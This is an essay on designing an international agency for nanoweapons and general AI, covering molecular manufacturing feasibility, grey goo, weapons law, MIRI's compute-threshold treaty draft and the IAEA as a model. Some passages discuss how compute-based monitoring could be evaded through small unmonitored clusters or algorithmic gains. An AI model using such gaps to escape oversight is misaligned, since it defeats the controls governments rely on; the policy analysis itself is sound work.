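# International agencies for governing nanoweapons and general artificial intelligence: design, obstacles and enforcement

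## Nanoweapons, general AI and the case for a joint agency

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices with features roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre in size. At that scale, familiar substances can change in strength, colour or conductivity, and engineers can begin to work with single molecules. A nanoweapon is a weapon that depends on nanotechnology. General artificial intelligence (general AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at or above human level. Nanotechnology is largely chemistry and general AI is largely software, so they have little in common as engineering. But writers on security have discussed them together since the 1980s, and some have proposed a single international system to govern both. Whether that is sensible depends on how far each technology has come and which of its features an agency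 could control in practice.

### Two kinds of nanoweapon

Some nanoweapons use nanoscale materials inside otherwise conventional equipment. *The Security Implications of Nanotechnology* (Ibrügger, 2005), a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, listed the likely uses: lighter and stronger armour, better camouflage, very small sensors, and computers small enough to fit inside munitions or uniforms. Governments were already funding the research. The US defence department was due to receive $276 million for nanotechnology in 2005, and the US Army had given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $50 million over five years for an institute to develop protective suits for infantry. Jürgen Altmann, a leading researcher on military nanotechnology, expected applications to arrive within 5 to 20 years, or by 2025 at the latest.

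Ibrügger was especially worried that nanoparticles could be used to deliver chemical or biological agents. The same materials also help defenders, because sensors that use them can detect minute traces of such agents. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on nanotechnology adds that more sensitive instruments could improve the monitoring of nuclear stockpiles and tests. Weapons of this sort may change how well an army fights, but they have little effect on how fast it can arm.

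Molecular manufacturing is a proposed technology in which machines build products molecule by molecule and can also build more such machines. No such machine exists. Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy officer, wrote in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* that a state with one would need only designs, power and basic materials to produce almost any kind of weapon, and that a build-up might take weeks or months. Vandermolen considered this the greatest direct threat from the technology.

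In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a Foresight Institute paper from around 2017, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann divide the range between these two kinds of weapon into four levels. Level 1 covers ordinary chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, chip-making and biotechnology. Level 2 is atomically precise self-assembly and the mechanical handling of atoms and molecules. Level 3 is small productive machinery, and Level 4 is fast, large-scale manufacturing with atomic precision. They place the catastrophic risk at Level 4, which they then thought was decades away. The scheme is useful, but its assessment of the lower levels is odd, because Level 1 includes biotechnology, whose dangers they consider serious and more urgent.

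### How molecular manufacturing would work

The process Vandermolen outlines begins with guided chemical reactions. A tiny machine called a fabricator holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on a workpiece, so that a bond forms only there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and collide by chance.

One fabricator would need thousands of years to build anything large enough to see, so fabricators would start by building more fabricators. If each round doubles their number, thirty rounds turn one machine into about a billion. The fabricators would then make very small parts, which other machines would join into larger and larger parts until the product was finished. Thirty doublings in size would also be enough to get from parts about a billionth of a metre across to an object about a metre across.

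Baum (2003) records in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* why K. Eric Drexler, who introduced the word "nanotechnology" for this idea in the 1980s, expected enormous output. Moving parts a million times smaller can complete their cycle a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery would make a million times as much product in the same time.

The designs have changed since Drexler first wrote. Early proposals relied on "assemblers", free-floating microscopic robots that carried their own controls and could copy themselves. Later ones put the fabricators inside a factory and make them depend on outside supplies and instructions. Vandermolen calls such machines autoproductive because they can build others of their kind only with extensive help. The distinction matters for accidents and also for an agency, because a factory can be located, although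 the one Drexler has in mind may be hard to find because it fits on a desk.

### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, said in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). He argued that a tool that controls every atom in a reaction would need many "fingers", and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Freitas and Merkle, who support Drexler's programme, reply that both objections concern mechanosynthesis (building by mechanically guided reactions), not self-replication. The distinction is correct but does little to answer Smalley, since a fabricator that cannot do the chemistry cannot copy itself either.

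Drexler and Smalley debated the matter in four letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003 with an introduction by Baum. In his opening letter, Drexler denied that anyone had proposed assemblers with fingers. He said assemblers would work like enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines of living cells, which bring reactive molecules together without gripping each atom. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so an enzyme-like assembler could make only what is stable in water, which excludes silicon crystals, steel, copper and most of the materials of modern industry. He added that if Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry that works without water, chemists had been missing it for centuries.

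Drexler answered that the factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would carry the molecules, and controlling their position would prevent most side reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If one set of conditions produced the wrong result, the designer would pick other conditions or another product. Smalley still disagreed. He wrote that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a simple arm can steer them along only a few. The reactions that would work reliably would form "a very, very short list".

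That last phrase matters most. Smalley's argument about water, that controlled synthesis needs a liquid, has held up poorly. In a letter of June 2004, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist had yet been willing to endorse it. This is one party's account, and silence is weak evidence, but the argument was always the easier of Smalley's two positions to challenge. His other position, that the list is short, is harder to dismiss. Only experiments can settle how long the list is, which nobody could do by argument in 2003.

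### What laboratories could do by 2026

The relevant experiments use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a fine probe very close to a surface and detects single atoms through a small electric current. Researchers have used these microscopes to move atoms for more than thirty years. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a variant that swaps the usual roles, so that tall molecules standing on a silicon sample act as the tools and the probe's silicon tip is the workpiece. In the paper's main reaction, a hydrogen atom moves from a silicon atom on the probe to a carbon atom in one of the molecules.

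Building structures atom by atom requires adding atoms as well as removing them. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had transferred units of two carbon atoms from tool molecules to reactive sites prepared on a hydrogen-coated silicon surface. A month later, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported both adding and removing atoms in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026). They used the two operations to make a variety of carbon and silicon structures that had not been reported before.

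These results are evidence against Smalley's broader claim, because they show that chosen reactions can take place at chosen sites under mechanical control, without enzymes or water. They do only a little to answer his narrower objection, because the few reactions shown to work on silicon are still a short list. The 2025 paper lists several obstacles, including making atomically clean probes repeatedly, checking the structure of the tip, and bringing several molecules in turn to the same spot. All of this work is at Level 2 on the scale that Peterson and colleagues use. Building a fabricator that makes part of another fabricator would be a much greater advance, and none of the three papers comes close to it.

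### Grey goo and its physical limits

The best-known fear about molecular manufacturing is that machines could copy themselves in the natural environment. In 1986 Drexler described artificial "bacteria" that might outcompete living ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, a scenario soon called "grey goo". Freitas (2000) made a first attempt to quantify this scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*.

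Freitas begins with growth that nothing hinders. The total mass of the machines after a time t is

M = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass at the start and τ is the time one machine takes to copy itself. The smallest plausible replicator has about 70 million atoms, weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. The carbon in all living things would suffice for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of such machines. To grow from the one mass to the other takes about 76 times τ, or a little over two hours.

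Waste heat makes that speed implausible. Freitas uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 million joules. The biosphere has a mass of some 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so the final doubling, in which most of the work takes place, would release roughly 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose this heat only as radiation, and it radiates more only by growing hotter. In Freitas's model, a rise of about 4°C lets an extra 10¹⁶ watts escape. At that rate, the heat from the final doubling would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or around 20 months, to escape. Faster machines are possible, but they would heat the planet more, which would make them detectable sooner. Even at the boiling point of water, the last doubling would need about 12 days, and above that temperature the machines would boil the living matter they feed on.

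The other limits Freitas examined are easier to avoid. Wind would take about a month to spread machines around the world from a single point, or less if they started from many places. A shortage of sulphur in living matter could slow copying by a factor of up to 41, unless the designer found a way to use less. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, cites Freitas for a time of about one week, which matches neither the two-hour figure nor the 20-month one.

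This reassurance depends on the estimate of 100 million joules. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory need a thousandth as much, in which case heat would hardly slow the process. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and noted that even after aeons of evolution, plants spend about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon. The 20 months is the point at which Freitas expected climate monitoring to notice the warming at once. That warning would help only if a defence were ready, and Freitas assumed defenders whose nanotechnology was as advanced as the threat.

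Specialists largely agree about the risk of accidents. Freitas considered it highly unlikely that a machine able to eat all kinds of living matter would arise by mistake, because designing one would take long, deliberate effort. Vandermolen reports that Drexler came to the same view, and Peterson and colleagues worry much more about deliberate abuse. An agency's designers therefore have more reason to start with the danger that a state or group will deliberately use machines under its control to make weapons than with accidental grey goo.

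### General AI, and how the two subjects met

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes out of the nanotechnology debate. Gubrud (1997) was an early user of it, perhaps the first, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can learn and reason with general knowledge, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. They need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Peterson and colleagues use a stricter definition, reserving the term for AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task.

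Frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, has come a long way towards meeting the first of these definitions. As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Their abilities remain uneven, and the methods for aligning and monitoring them are imperfect. It is also unclear how well systems that succeed in mathematics and software would run Gubrud's mine. But general AI is now a practical question for governments in a way that molecular manufacturing is not.

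Concern about machines that copy themselves is older than nanotechnology or AI in their present forms. Freitas and Merkle recount that Freeman Dyson predicted in a 1972 lecture that people would learn to build self-reproducing machines in the next century. Drexler linked this concern to AI in *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made the case for assemblers. In its chapter on the dangers, Drexler wrote that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threaten people and life on Earth. Drexler was then a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which may help explain the pairing.

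Gubrud made a military argument for considering nanotechnology and general AI together. In Gubrud's view, people had limited the pace of Cold War arms production more than materials or machines had, because people tire, make mistakes and sometimes refuse. General AI would remove that limit even if assemblers proved unworkable, since a fully automated industry can in principle reproduce itself, though more slowly than assemblers would. Gubrud argued that either technology could set off an unstable arms race, but most feared both arriving at once, because AI could speed up the design of nanosystems and assemblers could build far more powerful computers.

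*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the subject to a wide public. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering because the products of all three could copy themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and closely guarded information, these technologies would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Knowledge alone could be enough, and Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous lines of research. Hughes agreed about the danger but rejected this remedy as unworkable, and argued for global regulation with real powers of verification and enforcement.

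A quarter of a century later, only half of Joy's contrast with nuclear weapons holds for AI. Training a frontier model requires very large data centres full of specialised chips, as well as knowledge. But anyone who has a finished model's trained parameters can copy them as a file and run the model on much less hardware than the training took. Developers of open-weight models publish these parameters for anyone to download, and the best of these models are only some months behind the frontier.

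### What the two technologies share

The comparison below takes molecular manufacturing as its proponents describe it, since there is no working example to measure.

| Feature | Molecular manufacturing | General AI | Case for a joint agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use (both civilian and harmful uses) | The same factory could make medical devices or weapons | The same model could run a business or plan an attack | Helps a little |
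| Speed of copying | Perhaps 15 minutes for each doubling, on Gubrud's estimate | About as long as a file transfer, given computers to run the copies | Helps a little |
| Size of facility | A large programme for the first system, then perhaps a desktop | Very large data centres for training, much less for running a copy | Helps a little |
| Visibility | Poor, even at the laboratory stage | Good for large data centres, poor for what runs inside them | Hurts |
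| Maturity | Single reactions in the laboratory | In wide use | Hurts |

Hughes stresses that both technologies are dual-use. States have never managed to prohibit nuclear or biological technology outright, because they want the benefits. Hughes finds only slight progress, and only in bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses. The same reasoning would apply to a machine that makes both medicines and munitions, or to a model that writes both useful and harmful software. This is a good argument for having an agency, but a much weaker one for having a single agency for both technologies, since aircraft engines and fertiliser are just as dual-use.

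Gubrud expected the first practical assembler to cost billions of dollars and occupy many teams. Frontier AI has followed that pattern, with an expensive first success and very cheap copies. Inspections can achieve little once copies have spread, so both technologies call for controls early, while the work is still costly and confined to a few sites. One treaty could set out this principle for both, but two agencies could also apply it separately.

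The better reason for joining them is that each technology could defeat controls on the other. This follows from Gubrud's worst case. Suppose that one body limits AI by tracking advanced chips, and another monitors nanotechnology laboratories. A molecular factory that made its own processors would supply computing power that the first body could not track. An AI system could do the decisive research for such a factory on ordinary computers, outside the laboratories that the second body monitors. Neither has happened, and the first may never happen. The second deserves more weight than it did in 1997, because AI systems now do real scientific work. Someone has to monitor work that spans both fields, which is hard for two institutions with separate mandates and secrets.

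The differences in how the two technologies would be inspected count against a joint agency. Peterson and colleagues point out that nuclear activity is large enough to show up in satellite images, while hostile nanotechnology would involve a few people in a small laboratory using general-purpose equipment. They compare it to biological weapons work, which also depends on molecular machines and would need checks at the molecular level. They find cyber attack the closest comparison for general AI. If they are right, a nanotechnology inspector has more to learn from a biologist than from someone who audits data centres, and a joint inspectorate would combine people who share little expertise. They also distrust any central authority, and would prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal information to people only when an agreed tripwire is crossed.

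The most serious practical difficulty for a joint agency is that the two technologies are at different stages of development. Rules for general AI have to deal with systems that companies are already selling, while rules for molecular manufacturing would concern a machine that nobody has built and whose design is unknown. An agency that gave both equal attention from the start would waste effort on molecular manufacturing or lose time on AI. Rules meant for self-copying factories could also be mistakenly applied to sunscreen and solar cells because these too contain nanoparticles. The evidence supports a joint agency with most of its staff working on AI and a small group following the chemistry. It would be reasonable to enlarge that group when a fabricator first makes a working part for another fabricator.

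## What the agency would ban, license and permit

An agency for nanoweapons and general AI would need rules before it could start inspections. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, thought a treaty could either abolish a technology or regulate it, but not both. Later proposals combine the two approaches by banning some things, licensing others and leaving the rest unregulated.

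### Relinquishment and the replies to it

The case for abolition starts with Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous research, which Joy called "relinquishment". Drexler had proposed an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. In a passage that Howard quotes, Joy objected that the shield could attack the biosphere, as an immune system can attack its own body, and that shields against robots and engineered organisms would have similar faults. Joy concluded that no defence would be safe, so people could only stop the threat from arising by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

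Howard offers a precedent from 1949, when the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi advised the US government against developing the hydrogen bomb because they thought its existence would endanger humanity. The government built it anyway. Scientists will sometimes propose giving up a weapon, but this case gives little reason to think states will agree.

Hughes doubted that they ever would, since they want the benefits of dual-use research. He also argued that a ban would weaken defenders. After the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. A country that had stopped all work on smallpox and anthrax could not have developed vaccines or detectors for them. Hughes added that the abandoned technologies might have helped people survive natural catastrophes such as epidemics and asteroid impacts.

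These replies work best against a ban on whole fields, but Joy's wording allows for a narrower one. The Soviet example is evidence against a ban without inspections, such as the 1972 convention. (The United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol in 2001 but remained a party to the convention. Hughes writes incorrectly that it left.) The point about defence is the hardest to answer, because a state that had given up the research would lack the advanced nanotechnology that Freitas's defence against grey goo relied on.

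### Two drafts of an Inner Space Treaty

Howard sketched two treaties for "inner space", meaning matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Version A adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost line by line. Version B is a total ban, which Howard wrote mostly from scratch because the 1967 treaty offered no model for one.

| Subject | Version A: peaceful uses | Version B: total ban |
|---|---|---|
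| Basic rule | All states may explore and engineer matter at this scale, for the benefit of all countries | States may not carry out, support or encourage any such work |
| Ownership | No state may claim inner space | No state or company may claim it |
| Weapons | Bans atomically engineered objects that carry weapons of mass destruction, and all nanotechnological weapons; military staff may do peaceful research | No separate clause, since all the work is unlawful |
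| Institution | None; states deal with each other and the UN Secretary-General | A new Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology |
| Warnings | States report dangerous objects or phenomena that they discover | States report any known or suspected nanotechnology work |
| Private companies | Governments authorise and supervise them | Governments answer for them, and the organisation reviews how well they do so |
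| Damage | The responsible state is liable | The same, and the organisation may refer a state to the UN Security Council |
| Openness | States consult before risky experiments, publish what they can and open all facilities to visits after reasonable notice | A global verification system, with challenge inspections of former laboratories and unmonitored sites |

Neither draft defines a nanotechnological weapon. Version A would therefore forbid a rifle with a nanofibre stock, yet let a state own a molecular factory, the most dangerous item of all, as long as the factory had made no weapons. Version B bans the factory, but is so broad that it would also end the manufacture of modern computer chips, whose features are smaller than 100 nanometres, and therefore frontier AI. Howard concedes in a note that Version B's logic extends to nuclear power and nuclear research. Howard meant both texts only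 to start a debate, and expected regulation to win because of the money already flowing into the field.

### What existing weapons law covers

Some of Version A's ban on weapons is already law. *Nanoweapons* (2017), a discussion paper from the British not-for-profit organisation Article 36, finds that the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 together ban known toxic chemicals and biological agents in nanoscale form, as well as tiny devices for delivering them. The treaties still allow all of these for protective and other peaceful purposes. Article 36 also sees a strong argument that the bans cover new nanomaterials that affect living things in similar ways.

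Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, was less sure that the chemical and biological conventions cover machines. The chemical convention defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", but a device smaller than a cell might do mechanical, electrical or thermal damage. The biological convention might not cover hybrids of organism and machine, or devices with no biological parts. Altmann proposed that member states agree on how to interpret the existing texts. Under the chemical convention, any damage that an agent smaller than a cell does to life processes inside cells would count as chemical action. The biological convention would cover any microscopic artificial system able to enter the body. Altmann suggested that the review conferences of 2006 and 2008 could settle this, but in 2017 the group Article 36 still listed clarification among the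 open proposals.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has separate protocols for particular weapons. The first bans weapons that injure mainly through fragments that doctors cannot detect in the body. Article 36 asks whether this ban covers nanoparticles that doctors cannot find or remove. On the wording alone, it probably does not cover particles that are only a by-product of an ordinary explosion. Article 36 raises similar doubts about the protocol on blinding lasers and the rules on mines and booby-traps, and urges member states to study these questions and share their interpretations. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review the legality of every new weapon they adopt, but many do this poorly or not at all.

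Treaties that limit numbers of weapons have a different weakness, which is that they define weapons by weight or calibre. Altmann pointed out that a battle tank lighter than 16.5 tonnes with a new type of gun could fall outside every category in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia left in 2023.

The biological, chemical and conventional weapons conventions address particular weapons and the injuries they cause. Their most serious gap is that they don't limit how fast a state may produce ordinary weapons, which was Vandermolen's main worry about molecular manufacturing.

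### Altmann's preventive limits

Preventive arms control means agreeing on limits before a weapon enters service. Altmann judged the possible military uses of nanotechnology by their effects on existing treaties and the laws of war, on military stability, and on people and society. His resulting proposals are much narrower than either of Howard's drafts.

| Area | Proposed rule | Main exceptions |
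|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | Important civilian uses; parts of larger equipment |
| Small arms and munitions | Ban on those that contain no metal | Urgent need, if makers add metal patterns that detectors can see |
| Missiles | Ban below 0.2 to 0.5 m | Fireworks; devices that shoot a lifeline to a stranded ship |
| Small mobile robots | Ban below 0.2 to 0.5 m, armed or unarmed | Space exploration, damaged buildings, narrow pipes, surgery |
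| Larger armed vehicles and aircraft without crews | Ban on reusable ones; failing that, a person must decide on each use of a weapon | Cruise missiles, which are not reusable |
| Body implants and other manipulation | Ten-year moratorium | Medical treatment |
| Space weapons | Complete ban | Unarmed small satellites, subject to notification and inspection |

Most of these rules depend on something an inspector can see. Altmann deliberately ignored a small robot's software, its degree of autonomy and even whether it carried a weapon, because size and movement are much easier to check. For the same reason, most of the bans apply to civilians as well as armed forces.

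The limits on robots would be harder to adopt now than in 2005, because preventive limits are easy to adopt only while nobody owns what they ban. In 2005 most armed forces had no armed robots, and Altmann thought the United States would only have to give up mounting missiles on its Predator drones. Armed drones have since become standard weapons, and shops sell flying toys well under half a metre across. A ban today would mean taking weapons away from armies and recalling consumer goods.

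That is still true of molecular manufacturing, but Altmann proposed no limit on the factories themselves, and considered microscopic robots that stay inside the body too hypothetical for specific rules. Hughes reports that engineers in the field have proposed standards under which nanomachines would depend on particular supplies or could copy themselves only a limited number of times. This is a better starting point, and an agency could make it a condition of every licence.

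### Three triggers for AI rules

AI models can't be regulated by physical size, so rules for AI need some other trigger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, and sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. It is also meant to halt progress before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research.

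A rule can apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such a threshold as an "initial filter" for models that may be dangerous. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says thresholds are appealing because developers can estimate a model's training compute before they start and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better data or algorithms can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one, and work done after the main training, or while the model is running, adds abilities that the training figure does not reflect.

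Measured capability is closer to what matters, and MIRI would prefer to use it. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists, which may be too late. Tests can also miss abilities that the testers fail to bring out.

The remaining option is to restrict certain activities at any scale, such as research into training methods that use less compute. This covers advances that a compute threshold would miss, but someone has to decide which research counts.

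### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The draft uses all three triggers, with compute as the main one.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; approved techniques only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition's technical body authorises a safe use such as medical technology |
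| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The limit on further training largely targets open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already published, but they think preventing large modifications is feasible.

The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full rated speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. An illegal run on unmonitored chips would therefore be very slow, and MIRI hopes that someone would notice it. But MIRI admits that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters this small.

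Under these severe limits, people could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model at the frontier. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2025, took about four times as much computation. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. MIRI chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than legislation does.

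Once training is under way, the technical body can order a pause if a monitored model shows worrying abilities. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This makes the limits easier to enforce because nobody has to prove intent.

According to MIRI's summary, Article VIII restricts research on much more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites, better AI chips and new ways of making them. The technical body could monitor some of this research and prohibit the rest. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation remain unrestricted. This applies Joy's relinquishment to only one part of one field, which avoids much of Hughes's objection about lost benefits. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it necessary here because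 a compute threshold would not last without it.

### Why a compute threshold goes stale

Suppose that better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given capability by g each year. To keep holding developers to the same capability, the agency would have to lower its threshold from T₀ to

T(t) = T₀ / gᵗ

after t years. Scher and colleagues use a value of 3 for g. At that rate the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ in two years, and to 10²², the level below which the draft leaves developers alone, in a little over four. The hardware limit would shrink from sixteen H100s to one in about two and a half years. One or two years after that, it would reach ordinary home computers.

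The true value of g is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 across several estimates. The fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take between six and seven years if g were 2, but less than fourteen months if it were 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimates how much more capable models become for a fixed amount of computation, and its estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own scale of capability. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A threshold revised once a year could be badly out of date within months.

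The calculation assumes that the first threshold was set exactly where training becomes dangerous. MIRI believes that 10²⁴ is safely below that point, which would leave some margin, though nobody knows how much. The research restrictions are meant to make that margin last longer by bringing g down towards 1. If the restrictions fail, the compute threshold will fail some time later. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based governance will become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

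Another weakness is that the draft mainly controls the training of models and contains little about running them. This is more pressing now than when MIRI published the draft in November 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control its use, by more invasive means. AI already does part of that work, so an agency founded now should expect to need rules for running models from the beginning.

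### One agency or two

In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), Wilson proposed a single treaty covering nanotechnology, bioengineering and AI. Wilson expected the three to overlap, for example when an AI system designs new nanotechnology, and wanted a treaty that could cover future technologies without new negotiations. It would apply to all states, because dangerous research could otherwise move to wherever the rules were weakest.

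Wilson would have a body of experts decide, without a numerical threshold, whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If there were, states would have to regulate it or stop it, and its developers would have to rebut the concern before continuing. Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots that search for oil underground. If nobody could estimate the risk, states would still have to guard against the worst case if the cost was modest, for instance by requiring a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons. Laboratories above a certain level of danger would register internationally and give notice of regulated work, and scientists might have to remove sensitive details from their publications.

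A standard like this does not become outdated as a FLOP threshold does, but it leaves developers much less sure what they may do, and states could argue over every application of it. Wilson's case for common rules is also incomplete, because the paper examines existing law only for bioengineering, the only one of the three fields that Wilson considered an immediate danger. It therefore does not show what was missing from the law on AI or nanotechnology.

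Nanoweapons and AI need different kinds of rules, which is a reason to have two agencies. Limits on nanoweapons depend on an object's size, its materials or its effect on a cell, while limits on AI depend on computation, chips and lines of research. AI thresholds may need revising several times a year, but a size limit can stay the same for decades. If everything is negotiated together, a dispute over hypothetical factories could also delay an urgent agreement on AI. Governments avoided this sort of problem with nuclear weapons by using separate treaties to create the IAEA, stop the spread of weapons and reduce arsenals.

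The MIRI draft already links AI and nanotechnology, because its restrictions on new ways of making AI chips would oblige an AI agency to monitor molecular manufacturing, whether or not nanotechnology appeared in the agency's title. Much of the remaining work on nanoweapons does not need a new agency. Article 36 recommends handling each nanomaterial under whichever body of law fits its effects, which would leave most nanoweapons to the chemical, biological and conventional weapons conventions. The main exception is the self-copying factory, for which no existing body is responsible.

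The best arrangement is therefore one agency with two rulebooks that states could adopt and amend independently. The AI rulebook would take effect first and would need all three triggers. The nanotechnology rulebook could be short. It would permit nanomaterials and laboratory work on single reactions, license any machine that can make working parts for others of its kind, and ban machines that can copy themselves in the open environment. The licensing rules could wait until a laboratory comes close to building a machine that would need a license, which would be reasonable grounds for concern in Wilson's sense. The ban should not wait for that, because nobody yet has self-copying machines to give up.

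## Who would run the agency and what powers it would hold

The two rulebooks need an institution to apply them, and three kinds have been proposed. An inspectorate sends its own staff to check sites. A certifier judges whether governments regulate their companies properly, but leaves oversight of the companies to those governments. A joint owner controls the dangerous technology and prevents anyone else from having it. The choice is becoming practical, since more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

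### The IAEA's board and inspectors

The IAEA is the usual model for an inspectorate. All its member states meet once a year in a General Conference, but a smaller Board of Governors, with 35 seats, does most of the governing. Under the IAEA's Statute of 1956, the outgoing Board gives ten seats to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has none of those ten, the Board also gives a seat to the most advanced member there. The outgoing Board fills 13 seats this way, for one-year terms, and tends to choose the same states again. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, mostly by region.

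Each Board member has one vote. Most questions are decided by a simple majority, but the budget needs a two-thirds majority. No member has a veto, so the leading nuclear states can be outvoted even though they can count on a seat.

The inspectors may check only projects that the agency assists and activities that a state has agreed to put under inspection. Within those limits, they have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone whose job involves the nuclear material they are checking. The agency consults the state before it assigns inspectors, and the state may send escorts as long as they cause no delay. When inspectors find a breach, the Board tells the state to correct it and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and ask for equipment back, but it has no force of its own.

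States have argued over the Board's seats from the start. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, recounts that India warned in 1956 of a "colonial situation" in the atomic age if a few industrial countries dominated the Board. Egypt wanted any country claiming to be advanced to prove it. In 1988 a working group tried six formulas for allocating seats and concluded that no single factor was enough. Since 2015 Iran has complained that the advanced states' membership is self-perpetuating.

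The rules have also proved very hard to change. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. It takes effect only when two-thirds of all members have accepted it. Mayhew reports that by 2025, 68 had done so and 120 were needed. Eight of those acceptances came after 2017, or about one a year. The number required rose by about 1.3 a year, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025, because new states kept joining. If both trends continue, the amendment will never take effect.

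Some members cannot stand for election because they belong to no regional group and no group has to admit them. Kazakhstan joined a group in late 2025 after trying for more than thirty years, and twelve states still belong to none.

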